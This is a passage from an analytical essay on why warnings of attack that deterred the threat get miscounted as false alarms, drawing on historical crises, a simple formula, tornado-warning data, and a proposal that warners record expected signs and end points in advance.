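| Israel, May 1973 | Sadat probably considered one and put it off (moderate evidence, and historians disagree) | Perhaps in part (weak evidence) | Probably not (moderate evidence) |
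| Poland, December 1980 | Soviet troops were preparing to enter with Polish consent, but Moscow had not given the final order (strong evidence) | Yes, in the case of Carter's message of 3 December (strong evidence) | Probably not, or only slightly (fairly strong evidence) |
| Kuwait, October 1994 | Probably not, though Saddam may have wanted a piece of territory (moderate evidence) | Yes, by 9 October (strong evidence) | It very probably hastened the withdrawal (moderate evidence), but may not have prevented an attack (weak evidence) |
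| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes (conclusive evidence) | Yes, more than three months ahead (strong evidence) | It did not stop the invasion (conclusive evidence) and may have delayed it (weak evidence) |

In every case except Israel's, there is strong evidence that the adversary knew of the response. Egypt may have missed many of Israel's measures or thought they were routine.

Somebody suspected a bluff in each of the five crises. The suspicion was probably right about Saddam in 1994, may have been right about Qasim, and was wrong about Putin. Sadat's own claim to have been bluffing in May 1973 remains unproven. The Polish crisis doesn't fit well as either a bluff or a planned attack.

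Much of the difference in confidence comes from uneven access to the adversaries' papers. Ukraine is the exception, because we know an attack was coming in February 2022 without seeing Russia's closed files. If the warnings had deterred Putin, the proof that he had planned to attack might have stayed in a Moscow archive for decades.

### Nine false alarms out of ten

Proctor quotes a scholar who found that researchers in intelligence and peace studies share no understanding of what a warning should be or how to measure its success. Most people therefore judge a warning by whether the predicted event happened. Ikani cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's objection that forecasters may be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones".

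Suppose an intelligence service issues ten warnings of attack and its government acts on all of them. Four of the warnings concern attacks that would have happened if nobody had responded, and the response deters three of those attacks. One attack takes place, so a clerk who notes only whether an attack followed each warning will log nine false alarms. Six of these were false alarms, but the other three warnings helped prevent attacks.

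The general form is:

apparent false-alarm share = 1 − p(1 − d)

Here p is the share of warnings that concern real plans, and d is the share of those plans that the response deters. An attack follows a warning only if the plan was real and the response failed to deter it, so the share of warnings followed by an attack is p(1 − d). In the example, p is 0.4 and d is 0.75, so the apparent share of false alarms is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9. The true share is 1 − p, or 0.6. The clerk overstates it by p × d, or 0.3.

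Very different services can produce the same record:

| Share of warnings about real plans (p) | Share of those plans deterred (d) | Apparent false alarms | True false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |

A parliamentary committee that saw only the 90 per cent figure could not tell whether its analysts were nearly always wrong or always right. Deterring more of the real plans also makes the analysts look worse. If the government in the example had deterred only half of them, the apparent share of false alarms would have been 80 per cent instead of 90.

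The share of false alarms that are really successes depends on how often deterrence works, so the formula does not show that this share is large. If the response deters three out of four real plans, one in three quiet outcomes is a deterred attack. If it deters one in ten, only one in sixteen is. Writers keep returning to the five crises because somebody claimed that the response had prevented an attack, or might have, so these cases cannot be used to estimate d.

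Comparing heeded warnings with ignored ones can understate d, because governments tend to act on the warnings they find most credible. Suppose that real plans lie behind 20 per cent of the warnings a government ignores and 60 per cent of those it heeds. If its responses deter two-thirds of the real plans behind the heeded warnings, attacks will follow 20 per cent of the warnings in both groups. Responding would appear to have achieved nothing, although it had prevented two-thirds of the attacks it was meant to stop.

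A high share of false alarms may also be reasonable. Grabo thought the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet if analysts in early December 1941 had put the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10 per cent. If a service warned only of dangers with a 10 per cent chance, and judged those chances perfectly, nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms even if no response ever deterred anybody.

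### What the clerk counts as an event

Weather forecasters have a simpler problem, because a warning cannot deter a tornado. For them d is zero, and the apparent share of false alarms should equal the true share. *False alarms and close calls* reports that 76 per cent of American tornado warnings in 2003 were not followed by a tornado, but argues that the usual measures do not accurately represent the number of actual false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as verified only if a tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force. If one touches down just outside that area, the warning is recorded as if there had been no tornado.

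Military warnings are also tied to a particular time. In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo cites a study of 162 operations for which commanders had set a date. About 44 per cent began late, mostly because of weather or administrative problems, and another 5 per cent began early. If a spy had correctly reported the original date of every operation, about half would still have started on a different date.

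The way warnings are counted can make the same source look reliable or unreliable. During the winter of 1939–40, Colonel Hans Oster, a German officer, warned the Dutch of nearly every date Hitler set for the attack, which by one account was postponed 29 times. If each date counts as a separate warning, Oster's reports were a long run of false alarms followed by one success, but if they count as a single warning that Germany meant to attack, they were right from the start. Grabo quotes the verdict that Oster and two other excellent sources received "undeserved black marks" just before their final warnings.

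The warning itself may cause some delays. Grabo notes that commanders have moved attacks simply because they believed the enemy had learned the date. The warning then has the wrong date because the commanders thought it had leaked, but the attack is still coming.

### Secrecy, cost and denial

A response must be visible to the adversary to deter it, but the public need not see it. If Putin had backed down after Burns telephoned him in November 2021, and Washington had published nothing, outsiders would have known only that there had been rumours of a war that never happened. Ikani notes that scholars discuss intelligence successes far less often than failures, partly because successes tend to stay classified.

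Secrecy can mislead the analysts as well. Grabo argued that in a crisis they need to know what their own government is doing, because the other side's moves may be reactions to it. An analyst who doesn't know that an ambassador delivered a threat will see the other side's troops go home and may conclude that they were never going to attack.

The expense of responding to a warning is easier to see than the benefit. Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst, wrote that officials hesitate to act on warnings partly because they remember ones that proved to be "false or aborted positives", and partly because they fear paying for "unnecessary" measures. Officials who remember warnings this way group mistaken ones with warnings of attacks that were planned and then called off. Davis compares a government to a homeowner who pays for lights, locks and an alarm without being sure that a burglar will ever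 come, and who may face ridicule for it. After a year without a break-in, the homeowner has the bills but no evidence of any burglar who saw the lights and left.

Adversaries have little reason to admit that anyone deterred them. In October 1994 Iraq said its divisions were moving back to finish their training. In his memoir Sadat went further and presented Israel's mobilisation as something he had wanted. Critics in the warned country can quote such explanations as evidence that the danger was imaginary.

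Governments that responded to a warning often make the opposite mistake and claim a success. Macmillan, Brzezinski and Clinton all credited responses they had directed or designed with deterring the predicted event. Israelis counted the 1973 alert first as a false alarm and later as a success.

Miscounting matters most if it makes people ignore the next warning. According to research summarised by PrepareCenter, people who have lived through several false alarms sometimes reinterpret later warnings as harmless. *False alarms and close calls* questions whether false alarms really make people less willing to respond. However, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in that ratio raised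 expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The casualty figures are the better evidence, though unmeasured differences between the areas may explain part of them. If people react to a deterred attack as they do to a mistaken warning, a government will lose some credibility each time a warning deters an attack.

### An excuse that fits every failure

A forecaster could use the possibility of deterrence to excuse any false alarm, calling the warning right if the attack comes and crediting the response if it does not. An audience learns nothing about the world from a claim that no outcome can contradict, and a service that relied on such claims could issue alarms indefinitely without being shown wrong.

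Before the Independence Day holiday in 2015, the US government warned of possible terrorist attacks, and none came. The journalist Peter Bergen accused the government of crying wolf, pointing to the money that local governments and businesses had spent on security. Maxwell (2015), in *Chicken Little or Attacking Terrorist Strategy*, replied that extra vigilance might have led terrorists to scrap their plans. He wanted the government to receive credit "because we had an Independence Day holiday without a terrorist attack".

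The quiet holiday could not prove either Maxwell's case or Bergen's, because it could have been just as quiet whether a plan had existed or not. Maxwell may have been right that somebody scrapped a plan, and also that the government could not publish what it knew without exposing its sources. Bergen's stronger point was that the government had no specific intelligence, which is a claim about the evidence behind the warning and does not depend on the outcome.

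The objection is therefore correct that a warner earns no credit just because the predicted event did not happen. The possibility that the warning deterred the event is at most a reason to withhold judgment until better evidence appears. This does not mean that nothing could count against a warner.

Deterrence can't explain a failed prediction if nobody responded to the warning. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that the North would attack on a particular date. Grabo writes that neither the Americans nor the South Koreans had prepared for an attack, so no response can explain why the earlier dates passed quietly. Those reports were wrong at least about the timing, and Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted many of them.

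Observers can also test a warner's figures against the outcomes of a long series of warnings. Suppose a service says that 80 per cent of its warnings concern real plans and that its government's responses deter half of those plans. Attacks should then follow 40 per cent of the warnings. If the service issues ten warnings and the outcomes are independent, the chance that no attack follows any of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Ten warnings without an attack would be strong evidence that at least one of the figures was wrong.

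The service could defend its record by claiming that its government deters 95 per cent of real plans, which would give ten quiet outcomes in a row a 66 per cent chance. But it would have to explain why deterrence worked so much better for its government than for the United States in 2022.

### What to write down beforehand

A warner can earn the benefit of the doubt by stating three things before anyone responds. In the invented case of Norland, whose brigades reached the border on 7 March, the analysts might have written this:

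| What to state | Norland's analysts, 3 March |
|---|---|
| The expected signs | Within three days, ammunition and fuel will follow Sudland's tanks to the border, and its army will take over civilian lorries |
| The expected effect of a response | If Norland sends brigades, Sudland's supply trains will stop within days of their arrival. There is about an even chance that Sudland will call off the attack |
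| What would show the warning wrong | The supplies do not come in those three days, Sudland turns back before it could know of the brigades, or the brigades go home and Sudland still does not attack within two months |

The expected signs should be ones that would appear before the adversary can react. If ammunition has not reached the border by 6 March, that counts against the analysts, but by 12 March they can say that the brigades stopped it. Signs that appear after a response are also harder to interpret, because the adversary may be reinforcing its border out of fear of the brigades.

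The best signs that a country intends to attack are preparations it would not need for a bluff. In January 2022, Russia's blood supplies were a better sign of this than its troop numbers.

Signs of political change can be just as ordinary. Davis gives the hypothetical example of a friendly government that depends on its army's loyalty. He suggests that analysts watch the price and quality of rice, which affect the mood of junior officers' families, as well as informal newsletters and church sermons. He also wants policy officials to help choose and monitor the indicators. This would make it harder for analysts to change the indicators afterwards, but the officials who ordered the response have their own reasons to call it a success, so someone outside both groups should keep a dated copy of the list.

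Few warners say what effect they expect a response to have, but without that estimate nobody can test a claim that the response worked. If the White House had recorded in January 2022 when it thought Russia would attack and how many days publicity might delay the attack, Kirby's later claim of a week's delay would have been much easier to assess. Stating odds also helps, because a service that gives a response an even chance of deterring an attack cannot later count every one of ten quiet outcomes as a success.

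Britain had a test that could have shown the Kuwait warning was wrong, but did not use it in time. Mobley describes a plan the Air Ministry offered in January 1960, seventeen months before Qasim's claim. If a warning came that Iraqi forces were moving from Baghdad to Basra, three Canberras based in Bahrain would photograph southern Iraq at least four times a day, and interpreters would read the film within two and a half hours of each pass.

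Reconnaissance flights were politically awkward, and the first one over Iraq took place only after the landing. If photographs from 29 or 30 June 1961 had shown empty roads, they would have been good evidence against the warning, while photographs of tanks would have given some support to Trevelyan's later belief that the Iraqi force had turned back. In December, ministers approved a flight before committing a large force, and the results let them drop the alarm.

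Every warning also needs an end point, or it can never be shown to be wrong. A single date is a poor choice because so many operations start late. Norland's analysts could instead say how long a delay would still be consistent with their warning. PrepareCenter advises operators of public warning systems to define false alarms when they design the system. An AI developer can similarly announce, before a trial with novices, how little the unfiltered model would have to help them for the developer to remove a filter.

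Publishing such a statement during a military crisis would show the adversary which signs to hide and which to fake. A government could avoid this by giving a parliamentary committee a sealed copy to open once the danger had passed. The committee could then judge the analysts fairly, but a sealed statement would not help people near the border decide whether to leave.
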